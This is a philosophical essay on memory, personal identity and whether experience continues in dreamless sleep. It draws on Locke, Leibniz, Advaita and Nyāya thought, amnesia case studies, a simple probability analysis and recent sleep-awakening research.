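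Quasi-memory also gives Shoemaker a reply to Butler. We can establish that the woman quasi-remembers a toothache without first establishing whose it was, so a theory can use quasi-memory to explain identity without being circular. Shoemaker proposes that if she quasi-remembers the toothache from the inside, and the causal chain leading back to it has not branched, then she is the person who had it. He needs the branching condition because a person might divide like an amoeba. Both offshoots would quasi-remember the same toothache, but two people can't both be identical with the one who had it. Many later theories of psychological continuity use quasi-memory in a similar way.

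The philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in 1990 that this does not avoid the circularity. In her view, an apparent memory either presupposes that the person who has it also had the original experience, or is a delusion. Deleting the "nametag" that says whose experience it was does not help. Suppose that in the Lisbon case a man is sitting on the wall, and he seems to the woman to be her husband because he was Ana's husband. If she accepts the scene as it appears to her, she is deluded about her own marriage. If we remove everything that depends on Ana's life, too little may be left to matter for identity. Schechtman concluded that the "mineness" of a psychological state can't be separated from its content.

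### A man who did not own his memories

Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who they think could remember experiences without the sense that they were his. R.B. was a 43-year-old engineer who suffered a head injury in 2002 when a car hit him while he was cycling. Afterwards he had trouble with attention and language, and had lost his memory of the days around the accident. He could recall earlier events at will, including where and when they took place, but he felt that he did not "own" the memories.

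After his injury, R.B. could remember earlier events in his life without feeling that the memories were his. He described his memory of being on a beach with his family as a child: "As if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He could picture and even relive studying with friends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it felt like imagining something his parents had told him about their own college days. Other people confirmed that the events had happened. He did feel that he owned the memories he had formed since the injury. He was not upset at having to learn to walk again, because he did not feel that he was the one who had once been able to. The feeling of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no order that he could see, until after about eight months he seemed to own them all.

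Klein and Nichols conclude that one part of the memory system supplies the content of a recollection and another adds the sense that "I" had the experience. They think the accident damaged the second part, but only for events before it. If so, Reid was wrong that nobody can remember something without being convinced that they existed at the time. They also use the case against Schechtman. R.B.'s recollections were accurate, so they were not delusions. He also thought of the child on the beach as a separate person, much as he thought of his mother, so the recollections did not presuppose that he was the child.

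R.B.'s case supports quasi-memory less than this suggests. If he was still the same man after the accident, as most people would assume, he was recalling his own life without feeling that it was his, which does not show that anyone could recall someone else's. He is not a clear counterexample to Reid either, because he said that "intellectually" he had never doubted that the events were part of his life. So he was convinced that they were, but apparently not in the immediate way that Reid thought came with every memory.

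Rebecca Roache's 2016 paper "Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity" argues that Klein and Nichols's account of R.B.'s experience is implausible, and that the problems they raise for memory-based theories of identity therefore do not arise. When R.B. said that remembering felt like imagining, he may have meant that the scenes seemed to belong to somebody else, or that they no longer seemed like real events in anyone's life. Some of his remarks also date from after his recovery, so they are memories of what remembering had been like.

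Klein and Nichols acknowledge that they can't say exactly what R.B. had lost, or why his new memories felt like his own but his old ones didn't. They also leave open whether his recollections count as quasi-memories. Parfit's definition requires a quasi-memory to have the right kind of cause, and if that includes whatever normally adds the sense of "I", R.B.'s recollections may not qualify.

If R.B. recalled even one episode without any sense that it was his, then that sense is not essential to recalling an episode. But his case can't show how often this happens, or that healthy memory has two separate parts, because an injured brain may do things that an uninjured one never does. Klein and Nichols knew of no other documented case like it. They mention a brief report from 1964 that may describe something similar but gives too little information to tell. In a third case, from 1988, the patient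 felt that his memories were like stories other people had told him, but he had lost his memories and relearned his past from others.

### A sense of the past without memories

Some people with amnesia seem to have kept what R.B. lost, although they have few or no episodic memories. The patient known as H.M. lost only part of his episodic memory. Surgeons had removed much of his medial temporal lobes to treat his seizures, and he could no longer form new episodic memories. He didn't know whether his parents were alive, but he loved to talk about the guns he had owned when he was young in Connecticut, and he seems to have had no doubt that he was the boy who had fired them.

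At 79, after a heart attack had starved his brain of oxygen, a man called D.B. could not recall a single thing he had ever done. He did not know the year of his birth, and said that the British had discovered America in 1812. Klein and his colleagues asked him twice which personality traits described him. His answers were consistent and matched his daughter's description of him.

Klein also asked D.B. whether he felt he was the same person as before his heart attack. "Well not really," he said, because of his "head issues". But if the question was whether he had lived a long life, "of course" he had. In effect, he distinguished being unchanged from being the same man. Klein takes the answer to show that D.B. still had a sense of himself as lasting through time. Yet in the paper on R.B., published the same year, Klein and Nichols say that D.B. lacked a sense that he had existed in the past,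 and quote an earlier description of him as "unaware that he had a past".

Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, distinguishes feeling that one has continued to exist from being able to give evidence for it, which may reconcile the two descriptions. On this account, D.B. kept the feeling but had no memories to offer as evidence, and he became upset when someone asked for them. D.B.'s answer is not conclusive, though, because he lived with his 49-year-old daughter and could have inferred from her age that he had lived a long time, even if he felt nothing about the past.

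K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident, but he still understood basic facts about time. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to describe his state of mind as he tried to think about the next day, he answered, "Blank, I guess." Yet he could explain that the past is made up of events that have already happened, and that nobody can change it.

Patient B., whom Gustav Störring described in 1936, had been poisoned by gas ten years earlier and could retain nothing new for more than about a second. He always believed it was May 1926, and his older face in the mirror surprised him every time. Störring reported that B. nevertheless experienced each moment as flowing into the next, and could finish a sensible task however long it took. If that is right, someone can have a stream of consciousness and a sense of having lived before while remembering almost nothing of the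 previous ten years.

Klein mentions the British musician Clive Wearing as a similar case. In 1985 a brain infection left Wearing unable to remember new experiences for more than a few moments. He kept a diary in which he wrote over and over that he was now awake for the first time, and crossed out earlier entries that said the same. He seems to have believed that he had existed all along but had not been conscious, since he did not write that he had only just come into existence. He was wrong about not having been conscious, because he was awake when he wrote the entries he crossed out. A person can therefore sincerely deny having had recent experiences and still assume that he existed at the time.

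Klein concludes that people don't need episodic memory to have a sense of continuing through time. The cases support this for people who have lost their memories. But most of these people had remembered normally for decades before they fell ill, so the cases don't show that someone who had never had an episodic memory would develop the same sense.

The source of this sense is also unclear. One of Klein's suggestions is that it rests on people's knowledge of their own traits, which survived in every group of patients he and his colleagues had tested. But a man can know that he is stubborn without knowing that he existed yesterday. In the 2014 paper, Klein puts more weight on the plain feeling of being "I", which a person has as soon as they wake, without comparing the present with the past. Without such a comparison, it is hard to see why this is a feeling of having existed before, and not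 just of existing now. Klein had come close to admitting this in 2012, when he wrote that continuity over time "is not really sensed at all" but accepted as a simple fact.

The sense that a remembered experience was one's own can be wrong. R.B. lacked it when he remembered being the student in the lounge, although he had been that student. In the imaginary world of transfusions, the woman feels that she was in Lisbon when she was not. Her memory of yesterday's toothache comes with the same feeling, which she has good reason to trust outside that world. Her swollen gum also shows that the bad tooth was in this mouth, and so that the toothache was hers, provided that a body belongs to the same person from one day to the next.

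## Does having no memory of a night show that nothing was experienced?

The woman remembers the toothache, the lamp and the daylight, but when she tries to recall the hours between eleven and seven, nothing comes to mind. She might reason like this:

1. I remember nothing from the night.
2. If I had experienced anything during the night, I would remember it now.
3. So I experienced nothing during the night.

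The second premise is too strong. She can't remember what she was experiencing at ten past three on a particular Tuesday two months ago either, but she doesn't conclude that she was unconscious then. A more careful version would say that experiences during sleep usually leave memories that last until morning, and she has no such memories, so she probably had no experiences. The strength of this inference depends on how often experiences during sleep leave such memories. Similarly, an empty visitors' book in a village church is poor evidence that nobody came in if hardly any visitors sign it.

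### Does the soul always think?

René Descartes held that the essence of the soul is to think, and he counted sensing and feeling as thinking. On this view a soul that stopped thinking would stop existing, so it must keep thinking even in the deepest sleep. His account of memory suggests why nobody remembers these thoughts. According to Scribano, Descartes compared the brain to a cloth that small metal wedges have passed through. The holes close, but the cloth opens more easily there than elsewhere, and remembering is reopening them. If a sleeper's thoughts left no such weak places, she would not remember them in the morning.

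In *Of Ideas in general, and their Original*, a chapter of his *Essay*, Locke objected that defining the soul as something that always thinks assumes what needs to be proved. Whether he thought at all last night is a question of fact, which a definition can't settle. By the same method, he wrote, one could prove that his watch had been thinking all night. He regarded thinking as something the soul does, as moving is something a body does, and saw no reason why the soul must always think or a body always move.

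Locke also argued that unnoticed thinking makes no sense. He compared saying that a man always thinks but isn't always conscious of it to saying that he is always hungry but doesn't always feel it. If "thinking" means having experiences, Locke is right, since there must be something it is like for someone to have an experience. But he often infers that a man was not conscious of a thought while asleep because he knows nothing of it when awake. This does not follow, because the man could have been conscious of the thought and forgotten it a second later.

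In his most famous argument, Locke supposed that the soul of Socrates has pleasures and pains while he sleeps, and that Socrates knows nothing of them when he is awake. Waking Socrates then has no more concern for the sleeper's happiness than for that of a stranger in the Indies. Locke concluded that Socrates asleep and Socrates awake would be two persons. He also imagined two men, Castor and Pollux, who share one soul and sleep by turns. The soul thinks in each man while the other sleeps, and neither is ever conscious of what it thinks in the other. Locke asked whether they are not as distinct as Socrates and Plato. If they are, then sharing a soul is not enough to make the sleeping and waking Socrates one person either.

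The hymn writer and philosopher Isaac Watts replied that Socrates is one person throughout, because the same soul and body are involved in his dreams and his waking thoughts. This answers the Socrates case better than the Castor case, which involves two bodies. Leibniz, in *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, gave a more natural example than Castor and Pollux. The historian Sleidan was said to have forgotten, before he died, everything he knew. Leibniz thought that if such a man grew young again and relearned it all, he would still be the same man, and concluded that memory is not what makes someone the same man.

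Even if Locke were right about persons, the sleeper might still have experiences. They would belong to someone other than the waking Socrates, which is strange but not impossible. If people are sure they remain the same person when asleep, Locke's argument gives them a reason to reject forgotten experiences, but it provides no evidence about what happened during the night.

Locke's case is stronger when he argues from probability. He admitted that the soul might always think and "not always retain it in memory", but he found it much more likely that it sometimes doesn't think than that it thinks for hours and keeps no trace a moment later. He said that a man woken from sound sleep can't tell you what he was thinking. He also knew a scholar with a good memory who said he had never dreamed until he had a fever at twenty-five or twenty-six. This argument assumes that a thought would normally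 survive for at least a moment after waking, which is easier to accept than that it would last until later in the morning. The argument also relies on what people report when woken, and sleepers in laboratories report experiences more often than Locke supposed.

He also replied to the Cartesian explanation of forgetting, arguing that if the soul can think without the brain, it should be able to remember without the brain, and that if it can't, its thinking is no more use than the images in a mirror. The first half of this is a fair reply to someone who thinks that the soul withdraws from the body at night, but it doesn't count against the view that a sleeping brain produces experiences and fails to store them. The second half doesn't show that nothing was experienced, because an experience can happen even if it is useless.

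### Perceptions too faint to notice

Leibniz agreed with Descartes that the mind is never idle, but he rejected the assumption that people are aware of everything in it. He held that no substance can lack activity, just as no body is ever completely at rest. He thought that people have infinitely many perceptions at every moment that they don't notice, because these *petites perceptions*, or minute perceptions, are too weak or stronger ones drown them out. Someone cooking may not notice the hum of the extractor fan until it stops, and then realise that she had in some way been hearing it all along. Leibniz thought that people in deep sleep or a faint have only minute perceptions.

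*History of Philosophy*, an older survey, explains that he also took the perceptions people have as soon as they wake to show that they had perceptions while asleep. He thought that a perception can arise naturally only from an earlier perception, as a motion arises only from an earlier motion. Anyone who thinks that brain activity can produce the first experience of the morning without an earlier, fainter one will reject that principle.

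Even if Leibniz is right, the night may contain a gap in experience, because he does not count every perception as conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he thought everything is made of mind-like substances called monads, which all have perceptions, though only some have sensation or consciousness. He compared the lowest kind, such as the monads in plants, to people in a stupor or a dreamless sleep. On this reading, the woman's mind was active at three in the morning, but she experienced nothing. Alternatively, minute perceptions might feel like something, but too faintly for her to notice or remember. She would then wake with no memory of the night whether or not she had them, so her lack of memories would not be evidence against them.

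### "I slept well and knew nothing"

Philosophers in India had been arguing about dreamless sleep for more than a thousand years before Locke. Two schools, Yoga and Advaita Vedānta, held that consciousness continues in it. They did so because of what people say when they wake, not in spite of it. A 2015 post about Thompson on the blog ombhurbhuva quotes the Advaita philosopher Śaṅkara, who wrote that people wake with the memory that they "slept happily and knew nothing". Thompson traces the earliest version of the argument that he knows to Vyāsa's commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*, from the third or fourth century. It goes roughly like this:

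1. When I wake from dreamless sleep, I know that I slept peacefully and knew nothing.
2. I know this by remembering it, not by working it out.
3. I can remember only what I experienced.
4. So I experienced something in dreamless sleep, namely a peaceful state of not knowing anything.

The woman noticed that she had no memory of the night, but on the Advaita account she does remember it, as a state without thoughts, images or any other object. In *Waking, Dreaming, Being*, discussed in *Lecture Two* (Sangiacomo, 2023), Thompson describes deep sleep on this view as "an experience of nothingness". Similarly, a person standing in a completely dark room sees nothing but is still aware of the darkness.

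The Nyāya school, known for its work on logic, denied the second step. Its members held that consciousness always has an object, and that the self can exist without it. A person in dreamless sleep has no object before her mind, so she is not conscious, and when she wakes she infers that she knew nothing. Nyāya philosophers set out inferences in five parts. To prove that there is fire on a hill, one states the claim, gives the reason (there is smoke), adds the general rule (where there is smoke there is fire), offers an agreed example (a kitchen) and draws the conclusion. Thompson reconstructs the inference about sleep in the same form, as the school's Advaita opponents understood it:

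1. While I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.
2. This is because I was in a special state, different from waking, or because my senses and mind had shut down.
3. Whenever I am in such a state, or my senses and mind have shut down, I know nothing.
4. An example is fainting, or a blow to the head.
5. So while I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.

Nyāya philosophers claim that what feels like a memory is quick reasoning. People don't go through these steps one by one when they wake, but they could spell them out if asked.

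The Advaitins replied that the sleeper can't establish the second step, that she was in a special state. If her reason is that she knew nothing, she is arguing in a circle. If her reason is that her senses now feel refreshed and so must have shut down, she needs to have learned that refreshed senses were previously inactive. She can't have learned this by observing her senses during sleep, and if she inferred it from something else, she has to explain how she knows that. According to Thompson, this is why the Advaitins concluded that she must remember her ignorance directly.

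The circle is easier to escape than the Advaitins thought. The woman has spoken to her husband while he slept and got no answer, and he has watched her sleep through a thunderstorm. From cases like these she can learn what sleepers take in and conclude, without remembering anything about her own sleep, that she was not aware of the bedroom. But she can't conclude that she had no experience at all, since her husband may have been dreaming when he failed to answer. The example of the blow to the head has the same weakness, because people who have been knocked out also judge afterwards, from a blank memory, that they experienced nothing.

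The Advaita account also has trouble explaining how a person can remember that *she* slept well, because its defenders held that the sense of being an "I" shuts down in dreamless sleep along with the rest of the mind. They answered that the sense of "I" returns on waking, and the mind then attributes the lingering trace of not knowing to that "I". Thompson calls this answer clever. But on this answer the waking mind adds part of the report, and a Nyāya philosopher could ask why it doesn't add the rest too.

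The woman's report of her sleep may also be wrong. Just as some people with insomnia feel awake while they are asleep, a healthy sleeper can feel refreshed after a restless night. Her body might also register, without any experience, that she is warm and undisturbed, and she might become aware of this only on waking. Thompson accepts all of this, but answers that a single accurate memory of dreamless sleep would be enough to show that there can be experience in it. He is right that one would be enough, but the possibility of such a memory shows only that there might be experience in dreamless sleep.

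Thompson also suggests that the memory may be closer to Husserl's retention than to recollection. As the woman wakes, she might still be holding on to the state that has just passed, as a listener holds on to the last note of a tune. This would explain why people sometimes seem to feel that they have just been asleep without working it out. But retention would cover only the end of the night. Thompson says that consciousness could have vanished for long periods earlier, with the sleeper remembering only the conscious parts and running them together. Sangiacomo likewise argues that awareness could be present in deep sleep without being continuous, because a series of separate moments may be enough to link sleep with waking.

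### Trusting reports of nothing

In a commentary on Thompson's paper, Jennifer Windt set out three objections that someone who thinks consciousness stops in dreamless sleep could still make. First, researchers can't use reports of experience in dreamless sleep unless they can tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones. Second, to find out how common such experience is, researchers also need reliable reports of having had none, and Thompson had warned against taking a blank memory as proof that there was no experience. Third, much of his evidence came from expert meditators who say they can witness their own dreamless sleep, and they may be too unusual to justify new categories for everybody else.

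Windt thinks that the first two objections can be answered by looking at how scientists study dreams. Scientists treat a dream report as good evidence of a dream if the sleeper gives it immediately after waking and in good conditions. But they could not say which stages of sleep contain more dreams unless they also trusted reports of no dream given under the same conditions. Trusting one kind of report and not the other would be arbitrary without some further reason. Windt proposes to treat reports of dreamless experience in the same way, and to distinguish people who say "nothing" because they had no experience from those who say it because they had an experience with nothing in it. Thompson (2015) welcomed this argument in his reply, *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep*, and agreed that the meditators may be too remote a case to justify revising the whole classification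 of sleep.

The woman's inference was missing the premise that a sleeper who had an experience would have been able to report it. Windt's argument supplies that premise, but as an assumption that dream researchers have to make, and it could be false. Windt argues elsewhere that the assumption is also the best explanation of what people say about their dreams. Even so, it applies to someone who answers a researcher's question seconds after waking, whereas the woman is trying to recall three in the morning at seven, with several hours of sleep in between.

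### Could someone remember a dream she never had?

Suppose the woman instead wakes with a clear memory of arguing with a dentist on a ferry. Most people would say she had this experience while asleep, but two twentieth-century philosophers questioned whether her memory shows that she did.

Norman Malcolm thought the ordinary view of dreams was confused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* divides his case into three arguments. The first is that the only test of whether someone has dreamed is whether she wakes with the impression of having dreamed and says so. Malcolm concluded from this that it makes no sense to ask when in the night a dream occurred or how long it lasted. The second is that being sound asleep means having no experiences, so any evidence that a sleeper was experiencing something would only show that she was not sound asleep. The third is that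 nobody can knowingly assert "I am asleep", since anyone who is aware of saying it must be awake. Malcolm inferred that sleepers can't make judgements at all.

If Malcolm is right about the meaning of "sound asleep", the woman can be sure that she experienced nothing while she was sound asleep, but she can't be sure that she was ever sound asleep. Locke's complaint about Descartes applies here, because a definition can't settle what happened last night. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Rosenthal's distinction between two uses of "conscious" removes the apparent contradiction in having conscious experiences while asleep. A creature is conscious in one sense when it is awake and responds to its surroundings, and a mental state is conscious in another sense when someone experiences it. A dreamer could lack the first kind of consciousness and have the second.

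Malcolm also thought that scientists who used eye movements to detect dreams had changed the meaning of "dream". Hilary Putnam replied that scientists often find new ways to detect the same thing. If doctors discovered that a virus caused multiple sclerosis and began to test for it, they would still be talking about multiple sclerosis.

In his 1976 paper "Are Dreams Experiences?", Daniel Dennett proposed that the brain might put a dream together during sleep without the sleeper experiencing any of it, and store the result as if it were a memory. This challenge does not depend on what words mean. On his proposal, the woman would first experience the ferry when she woke and "remembered" it, much as someone might record a film overnight and watch it in the morning. Dreaming might not be like anything, although, in Dennett's words, "it is like something to have dreamed". He also considered the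 possibility that the brain assembles the story, or picks one it already has, at the moment of waking.

Dennett's evidence was a kind of dream whose plot seems to lead up to whatever wakes the dreamer. He dreamed that he spent a long time looking for a neighbour's goat, and when he found it, its bleat turned out to be his alarm clock. The French physician Alfred Maury dreamed of a long series of events in the Revolution that ended at the guillotine, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. Dennett argued that if the two men had experienced these dreams in order, the earlier parts could not have been leading up to a noise or a blow that had not happened yet, unless dreams can foretell the future. But someone who is already dreaming about a lost goat is quite likely to hear an alarm as a bleat. People also remember and retell the dreams that fit, and forget the many mornings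 when the alarm interrupted an unrelated dream. Maury's dream is harder to explain in this way. If he put the story together on waking, that would explain it, but it would not show that people put all their dreams together on waking.

Later experiments on lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming, count against Dennett more directly. He had suggested that lucid dreamers might only seem to remember having known that they were dreaming. The psychologist Stephen LaBerge asked frequent lucid dreamers to signal during their dreams by moving their eyes left, right, left and right. The eyes can still move in REM sleep, so the signals showed up on the recordings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one participant signalled on becoming lucid, again on seeming to wake up, and a third time on realising that this awakening had been part of the dream. The participant's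 account, given before seeing the recording, matched it. In another experiment, dreamers signalled, counted to ten and signalled again, and took about as long as they would have awake.

Someone could still say that the sleeping brain carried out its instructions without any experience. They would have to accept that unconscious processes can notice a mistake about being awake, correct it and keep time, and would then have trouble explaining why the same doubt doesn't apply to people who are awake. The experiments show less about ordinary dreams, which may differ from lucid ones. In one report LaBerge published, the dreamer is crawling along a pavement in San Francisco, wonders why, becomes frightened and only then realises that it is a dream. A signal sent at the moment of realisation confirms only what was happening then. It is natural to think that the dreamer was already having experiences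 while crawling, but the dreamer knows about the crawling from memory, even if the memory is a few seconds old.

### How likely is a forgotten experience?

The woman's memory can therefore be wrong in two ways. She may have had experiences that she can't remember, and she may seem to remember experiences that she never had. To see how strongly her lack of memory suggests that she experienced nothing at three in the morning, suppose for now that only the first kind of error occurs, so she never reports an experience she didn't have. Suppose also that before she considers her memory, she thinks it as likely as not that she was experiencing something then.

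If she has an experience at three on 50 of 100 nights like this one, and half of those experiences leave something she can report, she reports 25 and forgets 25. She therefore has nothing to report after 75 nights, and she did have an experience at three on 25 of those nights. Given that she remembers nothing, the chance that she experienced something at three is 1 in 3.

If nine experiences in ten leave a report, she forgets only 5 of the 50. She then has nothing to report on 55 mornings, 5 of which followed an experience, so the chance is 1 in 11. In general, if *p* is the probability that she had an experience before her memory is taken into account, and *r* is the probability that an experience leaves a report, then

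P(experience | no report) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

When *r* is 1, a blank memory proves that there was no experience. When *r* is 0, it leaves the probability where it was.

The starting probability matters too. A follower of Descartes who is certain that the soul always thinks sets *p* at 1, and no number of blank mornings will change that. Someone who puts *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5 should still put the chance of an experience at 9 in 11 after a blank morning. Locke and his opponents could therefore have agreed on what every woken sleeper remembered and still disagreed about whether the sleepers had experienced anything.

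Ruling out experience for a whole night is also harder than ruling it out for one moment. Suppose that each of the eight hours has a 1 in 11 chance of containing a forgotten experience, and that the hours are independent. The chance that all eight were empty is then (10/11)^8, or about 47%. The woman could be fairly confident that she experienced nothing in any given hour, and still think it slightly more likely than not that she experienced something during the night. The hours are probably not independent, since whatever makes her forget one experience may make her forget the next, but the claim that one hour was empty is still different from the claim that the whole night was.

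The second kind of error is reporting an experience that never happened. Suppose she has an experience on 50 of 100 nights and reports half of them, but also reports one after 5 of the other 50 nights. She then makes 25 true reports and 5 false ones, so when she remembers something, the chance that she experienced it is 5 in 6. On the 70 mornings when she has nothing to report, the chance that she had an experience is 25 in 70, or about 36%. If she were as likely to make a report without an experience as with one, her reports would not be evidence either way. Dennett's proposal is troubling because he thought dream reports alone could not show how often people report experiences they did not have.

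None of these rates comes from counting. To measure *r*, someone would have to count the experiences people forgot as well as the ones they reported. A brain recording would not solve this problem by itself. Windt points out that researchers use dream reports to identify the brain activity that goes with dreaming, so they can't use that activity as independent proof that the reports are right. Sometimes there is other evidence, as with the patients Thompson mentions who answer questions with hand signals under light anaesthesia and later deny having been awake. For them, *r* seems to be close to zero.

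We also have no reason to expect *r* to be the same for every kind of experience. A nightmare that wakes the woman at ten to seven is likely to leave a memory. The bare feelings and contentless states that Windt and colleagues count as possible experiences in dreamless sleep would give her much less to remember, and if she had one at three in the morning, she would have had four hours to forget it. So her blank memory at seven is good evidence that she did not have a nightmare just before she woke, but very weak evidence that she felt nothing at three.

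## What do sleepers report when they are woken?

To learn more about the woman's mind at three in the morning, someone would have to wake her then and ask. Sleep researchers do this with a method called serial awakening. A volunteer sleeps with electrodes on her scalp that record her brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). When the EEG shows the sleep stage the researchers want to study, they wake her and immediately ask what was going through her mind. She then goes back to sleep, and they repeat this, often several times a night. Researchers also use the method with sedated volunteers, according to the review *Dreaming during anaesthesia*.

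What sleepers report depends partly on how they are asked. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) describes a large study from the 1950s in which sleepers reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of those from non-REM sleep. This result strengthened the belief that people dream only in REM sleep. A few years later, the psychologist David Foulkes asked sleepers what had been going through their minds, rather than what they had been dreaming, and they reported experiences after up to 70% of awakenings from non-REM sleep.

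### Forgetting within seconds

People sometimes describe an experience to a researcher during the night and have forgotten it by morning, so a report given at 3 a.m. is better evidence than one given at 7 a.m. But the woman would still be relying on memory, because she would have to remember the experience while she woke up, understood the question and answered it.

Stucky looked for signs of this kind of forgetting in 69 awakening studies from 2000 to 2024. Sleepers described an experience about 10 percentage points more often when researchers called them by name than when an alarm or other sound woke them. The difference appeared only in non-REM sleep, where it was about 20 points. Sleepers also described more experiences at home than in a laboratory, and fewer in studies that ran over several days. The way a researcher wakes a sleeper can't change what the sleeper experienced beforehand,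 so Stucky concludes that many people who report nothing have forgotten an experience.

This is a good argument, but the studies differed in other ways, some of which may have affected the results. A gentle awakening might both help people remember real experiences and lead them to report ones they never had.

Some people also report far more experiences from non-REM sleep than others. Stucky found that chance, age, sex and the design of the study could not explain how much they differed. People who report more may have more experiences during the night, or they may remember them better.

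### A thousand awakenings from N2 sleep

*Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues, 2026) went further than most earlier studies in questioning people who reported nothing. The researchers recorded 196 nights of sleep in 44 healthy adults, with an average age of 26, and collected 1,024 reports after waking them from N2, or light sleep. The volunteers had practised answering the questions at home for a week. An alarm woke them after at least five minutes of stable N2 sleep, and a recorded voice asked what had been going through their minds just before the alarm.

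After 432 awakenings (42%), sleepers described some content, such as a thought, an image or a feeling. After 364 (36%), they felt they had experienced something but couldn't say what. Researchers call this "experience without recall" or a "white dream". After the other 228 (22%), they reported no experience.

Michalak and colleagues went further than most studies and asked the people who had reported nothing whether they had felt a sense of presence before the alarm, defined as a feeling of being alive, or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. On average, participants said yes after about half of these awakenings. Half of 22% is 11%, so participants judged that they had been completely unconscious before roughly one awakening in nine. This is an estimate, because the "half" is an average of participants' individual percentages, which varied widely.

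The share of awakenings that seem to follow unconsciousness therefore depends on what sleepers are asked. It is 58% if researchers count only experiences that people can describe, 22% if they also count white dreams, and about 11% if they add the sense of presence. A further question might reduce it again.

Participants also rated how deeply they had been sleeping and how sleepy they felt on waking. They rated their sleep as shallower when they reported only a sense of presence than when they reported a dream, a white dream or complete unconsciousness. They felt sleepiest after complete unconsciousness. These differences suggest that they weren't answering the question about presence at random. But someone who felt that she had been sleeping lightly might infer that she must have been dimly aware, and someone who was still very sleepy might be worse at noticing a faint memory. The EEG comparisons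 don't settle this either, because Michalak and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer in those analyses.

The classification also had no category for people who were unsure whether they had felt present, so they had to be counted as having been either minimally conscious or unconscious. The definition is broad too, since a feeling of being alive may not be the same as a feeling that time is passing.

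The researchers woke healthy young sleepers only from N2, and never in the first fifteen minutes of sleep or within ten minutes of the end of a REM period. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people are unconscious for 11% of the night. Repeated alarms also break up sleep and may change what people experience. Still, if even one report of unconsciousness was right, that sleeper had a gap in experience.

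### Deep sleep and REM sleep

The averages in Stucky's review do not clearly show that such gaps are most likely in N3, the deepest stage of sleep. The table also includes the results from Michalak and colleagues for comparison.

| Stage of sleep | Experience with content | Experience without recall | No experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (Michalak and colleagues) | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| N2 (Stucky) | 53% | 22% | 36% |
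| N3 (Stucky) | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| REM (Stucky) | 83% | 7% | 13% |

Stucky's rows don't add up to 100% because all 69 studies reported how often people described an experience, but only 22 reported the other two figures. His average for non-REM sleep as a whole is about 60%, much higher than the 35% that Boulakis and colleagues give. They rely on two sources, while Stucky averages many studies that used different methods.

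People are more likely to describe an experience after REM sleep than after N2 or N3. But Stucky found no significant difference between N2 and N3 for any of the three kinds of report. He suggests several possible reasons. Fewer researchers have studied N3, so a real difference might have gone unnoticed. Sleepers are hardest to wake from N3, so some blank reports may be missing from the data. Studies that include both stages often find slightly more blank reports in N3. Or depth of sleep may matter less to experience than many researchers have assumed.

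Michalak and colleagues leave N3 and REM sleep to later studies, so there is no comparable estimate of complete unconsciousness for either stage. If the woman was in N3 at three in the morning, the 11% may not apply to her.

### Can the EEG show who was having an experience?

Researchers might rely less on what people say when they wake if they could recognise experience from a brain recording. In 2017 Francesca Siclari and her colleagues proposed an EEG marker of experience in "The neural correlates of dreaming". They woke people repeatedly and compared the EEG before different kinds of report. According to Boulakis and colleagues, reports of experience tended to follow periods with more fast activity and with weaker slow waves over a "hot spot" in the cortex, which other researchers place towards the back of the brain. Particular kinds of content went with weaker slow waves in the areas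 that the same content activates in waking people.

This idea would help explain how two people in the same stage of sleep could differ, with one dreaming and the other experiencing nothing. But later tests have given mixed results. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), one team collected the recordings, and a second team tried to judge from the recordings alone, without seeing the reports, whether the sleepers had been dreaming. The second team did no better than chance. According to the 2020 commentary *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, some other studies have partly replicated Siclari's results and others have not.

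Bréchet, Brunet and colleagues (2020), in *EEG microstates of dreams*, also found a difference at the back of the brain. In non-REM sleep, a pattern of activity centred there was less common before reports of dreaming than before reports of no dream. But another pattern, centred in the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, was dominant when people were dreaming.

Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, studied people who sleepwalk or have related episodes when they partly wake from non-REM sleep. Asked immediately afterwards, they described an experience after 56% of episodes, reported one they couldn't recall after 25%, and reported none after 19%. As in Siclari's study, reports of experience tended to follow activation at the back of the brain. But they also followed large slow waves at the front, so slow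 waves alone don't show that a sleeper is experiencing nothing.

In an experiment that Stucky describes, researchers used carefully timed sounds to strengthen people's slow waves. The sleepers then gave more blank reports and more reports of white dreams. Stronger slow waves may have prevented experiences, or they may have made memories of them harder to store or retrieve. Any marker that researchers choose because it correlates with reports might likewise show only whether a person will remember an experience.

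### An experience of time and nothing else

Because the markers are uncertain, what counts as evidence of unconsciousness still depends mainly on how researchers interpret blank reports. Thompson describes how scientists came to think that slow-wave sleep involves little or no consciousness. When they woke people from it and asked them to report anything that had been going through their minds, people mentioned brief fragments or nothing. But the scientists were asking for something that had been in the mind, so a sleeper who had felt only a vague calm might naturally have answered "nothing".

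Windt and colleagues count an experience as a dream only if the sleeper feels present in a world. They think there are good reasons to expect other kinds of experience in every stage of sleep. If they are right, a sleeper who was not dreaming may still have been conscious.

In *Just in Time*, Windt had already suggested that the simplest experience in dreamless sleep might be a sense of "now" that has some duration. On this account, even the simplest dream has both a "here" and a "now". The dreamer may have no body and see nothing, yet still feel that she is at some point in a surrounding space. Windt thinks this is enough for a minimal sense of self, because it distinguishes the dreamer from what is around her. If the sense of "here" disappears, so does that distinction, and the dream ends, but the sense of "now" may remain.

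Windt calls this "pure subjective temporality". She thinks time is more basic than space because an experience, such as a thought, need not seem to happen anywhere, but she finds it hard to make sense of an experience with no duration.

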